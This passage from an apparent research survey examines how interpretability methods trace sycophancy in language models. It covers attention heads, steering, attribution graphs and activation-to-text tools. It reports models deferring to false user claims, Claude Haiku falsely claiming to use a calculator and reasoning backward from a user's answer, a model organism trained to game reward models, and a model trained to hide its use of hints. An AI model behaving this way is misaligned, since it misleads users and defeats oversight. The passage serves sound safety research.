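Gemma became more sycophantic, which shows that these heads were helping it resist the user. In our example, they would help stop the model from accepting Sydney. But Gemma's factual accuracy didn't change, so it can judge a statement without these heads and must have another source of information about what is true.

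The comparison also can't isolate the user's opinion, because both versions of the prompt contain an opinion and only its truth differs. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* makes this criticism and suggests that the heads reflect truthfulness rather than the opinion. Gemma also resisted most of the false claims, so the average signal could come mainly from prompts where it did not defer.

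Results from Qwen3-8B partly address that last doubt. The model agreed with every false claim in the test set, yet a probe trained on its activations from cases where the user was right or wrong could still separate true from false statements, with an AUROC of 0.85. This is probably the study's best evidence that a model can detect an error and still agree with it. Setting the shared heads to zero in Qwen3-8B lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma, so the same kind of head doesn't have the same effect in every model.

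Pandey also compared models before and after further training. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B share their base weights, but sycophancy fell from 39 per cent in the first to 3.5 per cent in the second. The number of shared heads fell only from 57 of 72 to 51. In a controlled version of this comparison, Pandey trained Mistral 7B to disagree with users who were wrong, which cut sycophancy from 28 to 2 per cent and left the probe's performance almost unchanged. A model can therefore become much less sycophantic without much change in how it represents falsehood, and good behaviour in tests doesn't show that training created that representation.

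### One weight matrix

Patching and ablation change activations as the model runs. Noël instead edited the model's weights, which affects every prompt. Any weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v and writes one output direction u, and σ sets its strength. The parts with the largest σ make up the matrix's dominant subspace. *Belief Without Justification* reports that this subspace of a single MLP matrix mediates sycophancy in ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Compressing it lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and amplifying it raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts.

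The eleventh model, Mistral 7B, did not respond in this way. Noël had predicted this from its weights, where compliance was spread over many parts of the matrix. Because the prediction came before the experiment, it is stronger evidence than an explanation found afterwards, though it covers only one model.

One researcher traces sycophancy to an MLP matrix and others trace it to attention heads, but these findings are compatible. Heads might bring the user's claim about Sydney to the last token, and an MLP might then strengthen it. Blocking either step would make the model answer "Canberra" again. An effective intervention shows one place where the process can be interrupted, but there may be others.

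### Steering and the two kinds of agreement

Steering adds a chosen vector w to the activations:

h′ = h + αw

The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reverses its direction. If a model rejects the claim about Sydney, researchers can add a vector for deference and see whether the model then agrees. If it does, the vector can produce deference, but the model may not rely on the same direction when it defers without the added vector.

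Vennemeyer and colleagues used steering to test whether a model treats agreement with a false claim differently from agreement with a true one. In both cases, the reply repeats what the user said. They call repeating a false claim sycophantic agreement and repeating a true one genuine agreement, and they study excessive praise of the user as a third behaviour. If a single tendency to agree produced the first two, changing one should also change the other.

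They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, such as which country a city is in. They filtered for questions that the model could answer unaided. For each question, the model had to favour the right answer over the next best by at least a factor of e (about 2.7), including across paraphrases, show little uncertainty overall, and give the right answer in at least 80 per cent of 50 samples. They then wrote out replies of each type, ran them through the model, and computed each behaviour's direction from the average activations at the end of the reply.

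In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreement with true claims and agreement with false claims were almost the same, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 35. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout. The model therefore seems to represent agreement in general before it distinguishes the two kinds.

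The steering experiments tested whether these directions could change behaviour separately. For each one, Vennemeyer and colleagues divided the change in the intended behaviour by the largest change in either of the others, then averaged this selectivity over layers:

| Selectivity of steering | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sycophantic agreement** | 23.1 | 26.3 | 6.8 |
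| **Genuine agreement** | 17.2 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| **Praise** | 22.4 | 11.5 | 36.8 |

The starting rates allow another explanation for these ratios, which look like strong evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Before steering, the model agreed with almost every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. A single direction meaning "agree with the user" would have given much the same result. Steering upwards along it would mainly increase agreement with false claims, because agreement with true claims had almost no room to rise. Steering downwards would mainly reduce agreement with true claims, because agreement with false claims had almost no room to fall.

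They also removed the directions for the other two behaviours before steering, and steering still selectively changed the intended behaviour. This makes it less likely that the behaviours share a direction, but the same starting rates limited what this test could detect.

Their test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, avoids most of this problem. Without steering, 49.8 per cent of Qwen3-30B's replies agreed with the user's misinformation and 5.8 per cent agreed with a true claim. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered the first figure by 4.5 percentage points and the second by 0.2. Averaged over both steering directions, the selectivity was 25.7. But genuine agreement started at a much lower rate, so it could not fall as far. Relative to the starting rates, the drops were about 9 per cent and 3 per cent, so the effect on sycophantic agreement was about three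 times as large. The two kinds of agreement seem to be partly separable, though less cleanly than the first experiments suggest.

Even perfect separation would not show why a model agreed with a user who was right, because the labels depend only on whether the claim is true. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) uses a definition closer to what we need, counting an answer as sycophantic if stating the user's belief changed it. To find a direction for the belief's influence, it compares activations with and without the belief in the prompt, while keeping the supplied answer the same. In our example, the reply would be "Canberra" in both versions, and only one prompt would contain the user's view. The resulting direction can't depend only on whether the answer is true, but it may still reflect parts of the user's wording that don't affect the answer.

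### Does the model register the error?

On Pandey's account, a model that accepts the claim about Sydney registers that the claim is false and agrees anyway. On a second account, the user's claim displaces the model's own assessment, so the model never settles on Canberra. A monitor might be able to detect a suppressed objection in the activations if the first account is right, but not if the second is, because the model would never have formed one.

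The lens results of Wang and colleagues favour displacement, since the correct option never built up a strong lead when the prompt contained an opinion. The opinion heads also favour it, because they act before the model retrieves an answer. The later heads that retrieve the answer strongly encode the correct option in plain prompts and the user's option in prompts with an opinion, as if the opinion had redirected the search.

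Joswin and colleagues make the strongest claim for displacement. They trained probes to read the correct option from the model's activations on prompts without a hint, then applied the probes to prompts with the physician's wrong hint. On questions where Gemma 2 9B changed its answer, the probes' accuracy in the late layers fell from above 90 per cent to about 5 per cent. They describe this as erasing the model's knowledge.

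But guessing would give 25 per cent, so a score of 5 per cent means that the probes consistently picked a different option, presumably the hinted one. In the training prompts, the correct option was usually also the one the model was about to give, so the probes may have learned to detect the upcoming answer instead of the correct one. The model might still represent the correct answer at another token or in another form. One of the paper's transcripts suggests that it sometimes does. Gemma correctly worked out that a diabetic patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, then chose the physician's option, which listed high bicarbonate.

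They also took the difference between the activations with and without the hint and added it to the activation without the hint. When the difference came from the same question, 63 to 82 per cent of answers flipped. This is equivalent to patching in the hinted activation, so it mainly confirms that the user's influence had reached that layer. When the difference was averaged over questions, no more than 7 per cent of answers flipped. This result is more informative because it shows that no general "trust the physician" vector worked on every question.

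An experiment by Shapira and colleagues also supports displacement. They set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two small models, choosing those whose removal would most raise the loss ℓ on sycophantic replies and sparing any that mattered for ordinary answers. They estimated the effect of removing a weight w as −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, a first-order approximation. Sycophancy fell on new questions and new forms of pressure, and other abilities were largely intact, but the models also became less likely to accept corrections from experts and reference works. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85 per cent when they used new sycophancy examples. The models therefore seem to process a user's claim partly with the same weights they use for other information in the prompt and partly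 with different ones.

The two accounts can both be right, partly because they concern different judgments. A model could register that Sydney is the wrong answer without retrieving Canberra. Pandey's prompts ask whether the user is correct, which calls for judging the user's claim. Most of the evidence for displacement comes from prompts that ask for an answer, which a model can give without judging the claim.

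Which heads influence agreement also depends on whether the user names an alternative answer. Suppose the model has answered "Canberra" and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This reply gives the opinion heads no alternative to carry. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same for this kind of objection as for one that named an answer. Several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer and appeared to suppress it. Genadi and colleagues similarly found heads that attend more to the user's disagreement just before the model answers again. The model seems to override an answer it still represents, but "Canberra" is also in the conversation by then, so these heads may only be retrieving it from the earlier reply.

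Training may produce these behaviours at different stages. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from base models trained only to predict text to the released assistants. They measured how far a claim moves the model separately from how firmly it held its answer:

gap = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

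push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

If the model prefers Canberra to Sydney by a gap of 3, a push of 2 leaves its answer unchanged and a push of 4 makes it switch. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable source's. The tendency to drop an answer after a bare objection was largely absent from base models but present in every version with further training. When the objection named an alternative, most of those versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. A model weighing evidence should keep firmly held answers more often, so Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance.

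On current evidence, displacement better explains what happens when a user names a wrong answer in the question, and overriding better explains why a model gives in to a bare objection. A more decisive experiment would use prompts where the model adopts "Sydney", check whether its activations mark the claim as false, and then strengthen that signal. If the model returned to "Canberra", it had been failing to use information that the claim was false. If it rejected "Sydney" without giving the right answer, both accounts would be partly correct.

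### What interventions can miss

The first problem is that other components can compensate for the ones removed. In Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the outputs of Pandey's 57 shared heads with their averages changed sycophancy by 3.5 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from the effect of doing the same to random heads. Projection ablation, which removes a direction regardless of which component wrote it, raised sycophancy by 10.5 points. Pandey concludes that other pathways compensated for the missing heads. This is plausible, but it means that when ablating a component in a large model has little effect, that is weak evidence that the component doesn't matter.

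Large interventions can also create effects of their own. Pandey switched off all 1,600 attention heads in Phi-4 and restored just one, which raised agreement from 1 to 41 per cent. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring just two of the shared heads in the same way returned agreement to its normal rate, even though silencing the shared heads in the intact model increases agreement. These results don't show what the heads usually do, because a model with almost no working attention is so far from its normal state.

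A good control intervenes on unrelated components with outputs of similar size. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the shared heads changed the difference between the agreeing and disagreeing logits by 3.91, while zeroing matched heads changed it by 0.61. In Mistral 7B, the changes were 0.45 and 0.31, so disturbing the model in general could account for much of the effect there.

Editing a model can have side effects outside the behaviour that researchers measure. *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, a companion paper by Noël, reports that compressing the weight matrix too much damages other abilities. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of the same problem that Shapira and colleagues found. If an edited model stops saying "Sydney" because it no longer accepts anything it reads in the prompt, the edit hasn't isolated deference to the user.

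Most of these experiments use models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the weights and testing every head in a large model takes a lot of computation. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) compared 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters and found that vulnerability to sycophancy depended mainly on size. Training to follow instructions could make small models less robust, but usually made large ones more robust. A mechanism found in an 8-billion-parameter model may therefore have a different role, or much less influence, in the far larger models that most people use.

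The questions also have known correct answers, and researchers usually select ones that the model gets right on its own but wrong under pressure, so the results may not carry over to matters of opinion. When Pandey used claims about contested matters, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads were active, but the direction they wrote was nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors. Silencing these heads made Gemma-2-2B slightly more inclined to agree and Llama 3.3 70B slightly less.

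Patching requires only two runs with different answers, so it works without an answer key. It is harder to use when the user correctly says "Canberra", because the model gives the same answer with and without the opinion, and there may be almost no difference between the runs to recover. Researchers could instead take the outputs of the opinion heads from a prompt where the user says "Sydney" and insert them into the prompt where the user says "Canberra". If the answer changed to "Sydney", that would show that the user's view can control the answer through those heads. If the answer stayed the same, the model would have enough support for "Canberra" from elsewhere. Neither result would fully establish how much the user's correct view contributed to the original reply.

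## Tracing how a single answer was computed

Patching and ablation test parts of a model that researchers have already chosen, such as a layer or a list of attention heads. Circuit tracing starts from one token of a reply and works backwards, first to the features that promoted it, then to the features that activated those, and so on to the words of the prompt. This produces an attribution graph, which maps how features influenced one another and the answer on that prompt. For the subtraction example, we would hope to see whether the 6 in the reply came from the 18 and the 12 or from the user's own 6.

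### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method, which they developed at Anthropic. An MLP layer computes with many small units called neurons. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which would make a map of them hard to read. The researchers therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLP layers using features that are easier to interpret. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a(ℓ) and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

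a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The weights in E and D are trained to minimise the squared difference between ŷ and the true MLP output, plus a penalty for active features. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero, which turns most features off. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

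Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model, but its errors build up from layer to layer. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the reconstruction differs from the true MLP output. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token position takes from the others, at the values the original model computed. On that prompt, the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original.

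With the attention patterns fixed, the direct influence of a source feature s on a target t is its activation times a weight:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The weight w combines all the direct paths from s to t. A target's total input is the sum of the influences on it. For example, if features for 18 and 12 together contribute 1.2 to a "say 6" feature and a feature for the user's 6 contributes 0.4, three quarters of this input comes from the numbers in the question.

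Even a short prompt can have millions of these connections, so the researchers keep only those that matter most to the answer. They take the sizes of the influences, rescale them so that the inputs to each target sum to 1, and add up the paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Here A is the table of rescaled influences, A² covers two-step paths, and so on. Removing the nodes and connections with little total influence typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by about 20 per cent. The researchers then group related features by hand.

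The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers inhibit a group of features in the original model, usually by reversing the sign of their activations, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 shows an example of a real calculation, in which some paths estimate the rough size of the sum and another works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9. Inhibiting the features for the 9 gave 91, but keeping the rough size and adding 6 to 6 would have given 92, so the graph doesn't describe the arithmetic exactly.

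### One square root and two cosines

Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to compare Haiku's written reasoning with its computation on three problems. One required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that Haiku computed the square root of 64 and used the result, 8, so this step of the written reasoning was faithful.

The other two problems needed the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't compute directly. One reply included the claim that Haiku had used a calculator, though it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, and the researchers concluded that Haiku was probably guessing. They couldn't rule out a computation that the graph had missed. For instance, the model might produce certain digits more often because cosines are most often close to 1 or −1. Anyone who knows which tools the model has can tell that the calculator claim is false without using the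 graph.

In the last problem, Haiku had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product 4. The graph showed that features for the user's 4 and for the multiplication by 5 had activated a feature for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which then promoted the digit 8. Haiku had worked backward from the user's answer to the cosine, although its written solution started with the cosine. Checking the cosine would not have revealed this, because its true value in radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8.

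Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited each group of features in this backward path. Inhibiting the "say 8" features or the "4 ÷ 5" features made Haiku less likely to write a number beginning with 8. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved its reply away from 0.8. These features were therefore among the causes of Haiku's answer.

They also changed the answer the user suggested. On the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at whatever the user suggested. On the square-root problem, it always computed the root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, though its reasoning sometimes included doubts about its own work.

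This last experiment is a version of the reversal test. It shows that the user's number controlled the answer to the cosine problem, and the graph shows how by tracing the division that produced 0.8. The user had also suggested an answer to the square-root problem. Haiku could have worked backwards from that suggestion, but the graph shows that it calculated its answer instead.

### What the graphs leave out

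These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the cosine problem as somewhat artificial, and they already had a clear guess about what they would find. Investigating an ordinary reply without a particular suspicion would be harder.

The graph also doesn't show why Haiku attended to the user's 4, because the method takes attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features related to sycophancy or to using hints were involved. Ameisen and colleagues give another example of this limitation, a graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. That graph traces the reply "B" to a feature that is active on the option labelled B, but it doesn't show how the model identified that option, 1945, as correct.

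This gap is especially serious for sycophancy, because attention carries the user's opinion to the answer. Suppose the graph for 18 − 12 shows a strong connection from the user's 6 to the reply. The model may have copied the 6 without subtracting, or it may have worked out the answer first and attended to the user's 6 because it matched. With the attention patterns fixed, both processes could produce the same connection.

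*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended attribution graphs to cover how attention is computed. How much an attention head at one position attends to another depends on how well the query computed at the first position matches the key computed at the second. The method explains each match by pairs of features, one from the query position and one from the key position.

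Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a preliminary study of how such pairs can lead to a wrong answer. Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. Features for harm on the key side and for refusal on the query side had reduced attention to the correct option. Steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent. The same kind of analysis might show what drew Haiku's attention to the user's 4.

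Graphs normally show only active features, so they can also miss the effect of a feature being switched off. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names suppress. If a user's confidence similarly suppressed a "this claim is wrong" feature, that feature would not appear in the graph. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph, but only if they already suspect it matters.

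The replacement can also reach the same output through a different computation. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the replacement and to the original, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but grew substantially further apart over later layers. The cross-layer design can merge several steps of the original computation into one, which makes the graph easier to read but less accurate.

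Finding no sign of deference in a graph is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues think that failing to find a problem in a safety audit should change the auditor's opinion only modestly.

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make these graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for open models, and Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since built their own versions of the method.

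### A model with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also traced replies from a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw. Marks and colleagues had trained this one to seek high scores from reward models, which rate replies during training, by exploiting their supposed biases. The model first learned about these biases from documents describing a fictional study. Further training rewarded it for acting on some of them and penalised it for mentioning them. It also began to act on biases it had only read about, which suggests it had learned the general goal of seeking high scores from reward models.

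The researchers trained a new transcoder with 10 million features and found one that represented the biases. It was active on all 100 short prompts they wrote, which were formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant. Without that format, the feature was active on only one of the prompts, a request for a poem, which relates to one of the biases. The training seems to have tied the goal to the assistant's role.

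A feature that is active in every conversation can't by itself explain any particular reply, so the researchers also traced three replies that showed the biases. One supposed bias is towards ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. When the model was about to add such a verse, inhibiting the bias features cut its probability from about 48 to 12 per cent. In another reply, the user had asked for the top law schools. After listing them, the model recommended calling the emergency services about crimes in 42 per cent of samples and voting in 56 per cent. Inhibiting the bias features reduced these figures to 6 per cent and zero.

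The third reply had more than one cause. The model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, in line with a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. The graph showed only a weak path from the bias features to this answer. Stronger paths came from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, which training had apparently connected directly to chocolate. But inhibiting the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". The hidden goal seems to have added a small but decisive amount to the strong support the answer already had. An intervention alone would have made that goal look like the main cause.

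If deference and calculation both supported an agreeing reply, a graph could likewise estimate how much each contributed. But here the researchers already knew the goal and had trained the transcoder on data that included the documents describing the biases. A flaw that no document described might not have such a recognisable feature.

### Comparing the computation with the written reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained researcher usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph, and a long chain of thought would need many graphs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) automates the comparison with a system called CIE-Scorer.

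For each sentence of the reasoning, CIE-Scorer selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It traces the circuit for those tokens only, and a small neural network turns the circuit into a vector. To represent the written sentence, CIE-Scorer averages the model's activations over the sentence's tokens at one layer, then converts the average into the same format. It then builds two graphs of the whole chain of reasoning, an internal one from the circuits and an external one from the written sentences. In both graphs, each node is a sentence, and the links reflect the sentences' order and similarity.

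The unfaithfulness score is the distance between the two graphs:

s = min over π of Σ [α(A(i,j) − A′(k,l))² + (1 − α)‖x(i) − x′(k)‖²] π(i,k) π(j,l)

Here x and x′ are the sentence vectors in the two graphs, A and A′ are the link strengths, and π matches the sentences of one graph to those of the other. The first term compares the links, the second compares the sentences, and α sets their relative weight. If the score is above a threshold, CIE-Scorer labels the reasoning unfaithful.

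Shen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. They compared it with a language model used to judge the text and with CRV, an earlier method that traces every token.

| Accuracy | CIE-Scorer | Language-model judge | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Logic (LogicQA)** | 69.0% | 52.9% | Ran out of memory |
| **Misconceptions (TruthfulQA)** | 78.0% | 61.1% | 68.0% |
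| **Algebra (AQuA)** | 77.0% | 73.7% | 63.0% |
| **Biomedicine (HLE-Bio)** | 78.0% | 70.2% | Ran out of memory |

The circuits do seem to contribute. Without the network that encodes them, CIE-Scorer's average accuracy fell from 75.5 to 65.5 per cent.

However, people assigned the correct labels using set criteria, such as whether the reasoning seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness by reading applies to them. Shen and colleagues also trained the system on these labels, to make the distance small for reasoning labelled faithful and large for reasoning labelled unfaithful. The results therefore show that circuits help predict human judgements of faithfulness, which may differ from whether the reasoning matched the computation.

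The learned distance also depends on the subject. Shen and colleagues trained CIE-Scorer on one dataset and tested it on another. In most transfers involving algebra, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was less than half that of a version trained on the test subject. A better test would use replies where researchers know that a hint determined the answer.

### A model trained to use hints silently

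In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar built a model that could supply such replies by using reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing plausible reasoning. The model answered 98 per cent of questions correctly with hints and 38 per cent without, and never mentioned a hint in its reasoning. This gap in accuracy clearly shows that its answers depended on the hints, whereas researchers had to infer which answers did so in the hint experiments.

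Singhal and Kumar then applied cross-layer transcoders that other researchers had trained on the original Gemma. The extra training had presumably added new computation where these transcoders reconstructed the new model's activations badly. Most of the change was in layers 20 to 23. Two features that had been inactive in the original model were active in the new one on every prompt Singhal and Kumar tested.

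Reconstruction errors followed almost the same pattern for correct and wrong hints, with a correlation of 0.971. Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model has a concealment mechanism that works regardless of what the hint says. But they also found that about a tenth of the total change was specific to hints, and that the transcoders couldn't distinguish reading a hint from harmless format changes. If most of the change concerns format, the errors would be similar for correct and wrong hints even without such a mechanism. The transcoders showed that training had changed the model, but they didn't identify which part of the change handled the hint.

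### Neurons as the units of a graph

Many of these difficulties come from the transcoder, which researchers adopted because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. If neurons were interpretable, researchers could trace the original MLP layers directly, without reconstruction error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons were as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and then built a method that traces neurons directly.

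In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence against neurons. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate half of the neuron. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. The exact figures depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

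At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) by examining both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

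Readable neurons are useful in a graph only if the graph doesn't need too many of them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. In reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Graphs for large models could therefore be very big even if every neuron in them had a clear meaning. Researchers would also have to explain the attention patterns.

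Neurons may be most useful for studying what training has changed, since a model has the same neurons before and after fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and reports that this helps auditors find hidden behaviours. The same comparison might work on the silent-hint model, where transcoders from the original Gemma could not isolate the use of hints.

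Anthropic's interpretability team now puts less emphasis on breaking whole models down into components. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has turned towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, including investigating what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

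## Translating activations into readable text

A trained researcher needs an hour or two to read one attribution graph, and a probe can test for only one thing. Several groups have tried to make activations easier to interpret by training models to translate them into text. In the subtraction example, we could take the activation just before the model's answer and get a description anyone could understand, such as "18 − 12 is 6, which matches the user's figure" or "the user thinks it is 6, so agree". But it is hard to know whether the activation contains what the text describes, because a language model could write either sentence by guessing.

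### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a placeholder token. Near the start of the network, they add the activation h to the oracle's own vector r at the placeholder, after scaling h to the length of r:

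r′ = r + ‖r‖ h / ‖h‖

The oracle then writes its answer in the usual way. Its training questions need known answers, so some are about an instruction in the original conversation that the oracle can't see, and others have it predict the words just before or after the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that these oracles could recover secrets that a model had learned through fine-tuning and that never came up in its conversations.

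A question can prompt a false answer. If we ask an oracle whether a model is deferring to the user, it may answer yes because deference is plausible, whatever the activation contains. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic report that rewording a question could raise or lower the scores of several oracles they trained for Claude Opus 4.6 by 10 per cent. When they asked one oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

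### The J-lens

The J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, needs no second model and no question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced it as a refinement of the logit lens, which works badly in early layers because the model may represent the same content differently there. The J-lens first corrects for what the later layers usually do. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a small change in the activation at token t would change the final-layer activations at that token and every later one. They then average the result over a thousand prompts:

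J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here norm is a rescaling step, W converts a final-layer vector into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model write, either next or later. Leaving out J(ℓ) gives the logit lens.

These words affect what the model reports. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens, and swapping the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". In similar trials across fourteen categories, the swapped-in item became one of the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

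However, a list of single words doesn't show how the concepts relate. If "six" were at the top of the list, we couldn't tell whether the model had calculated it or copied it. The lens can also miss information that the model uses but isn't ready to put into words. When a passage called for an adjective next, the model supplied one, but "adjective" appeared in the J-lens only if the researchers had asked which part of speech was coming. A user's opinion might also influence an answer without appearing in the lens.

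### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder writes whole sentences about an activation and, unlike an oracle, can learn without a set of questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, and Chalnev independently arrived at a similar one. It uses two models, the verbaliser and the reconstructor, both made from copies of the target model, which is the model under study:

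1. The target model processes some text. The researchers save the activation h at one layer and token, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbaliser receives h in its prompt, in the place where a token's vector would normally go, and writes a description z.
3. The reconstructor reads only z and produces a vector, AR(z), that should match h.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors:

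loss = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the mean activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor reduces this to 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. Perfect reconstruction would give 1.

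At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because the target model has never received a middle-layer activation as if it were a word. The researchers therefore give the verbaliser and the reconstructor a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 write a short summary of what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. They then train the verbaliser to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

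Reinforcement learning then improves on the summaries. The verbaliser samples descriptions of each activation, and each description earns the reward

r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that earn higher rewards, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to turn the new descriptions back into activations. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing from drifting too far from the style of the warm start. The finished autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

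The loss does not require descriptions to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and some early runs without the warm start degenerated into garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers checked the finished versions for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French before reconstruction. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

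### The tool that returned 492

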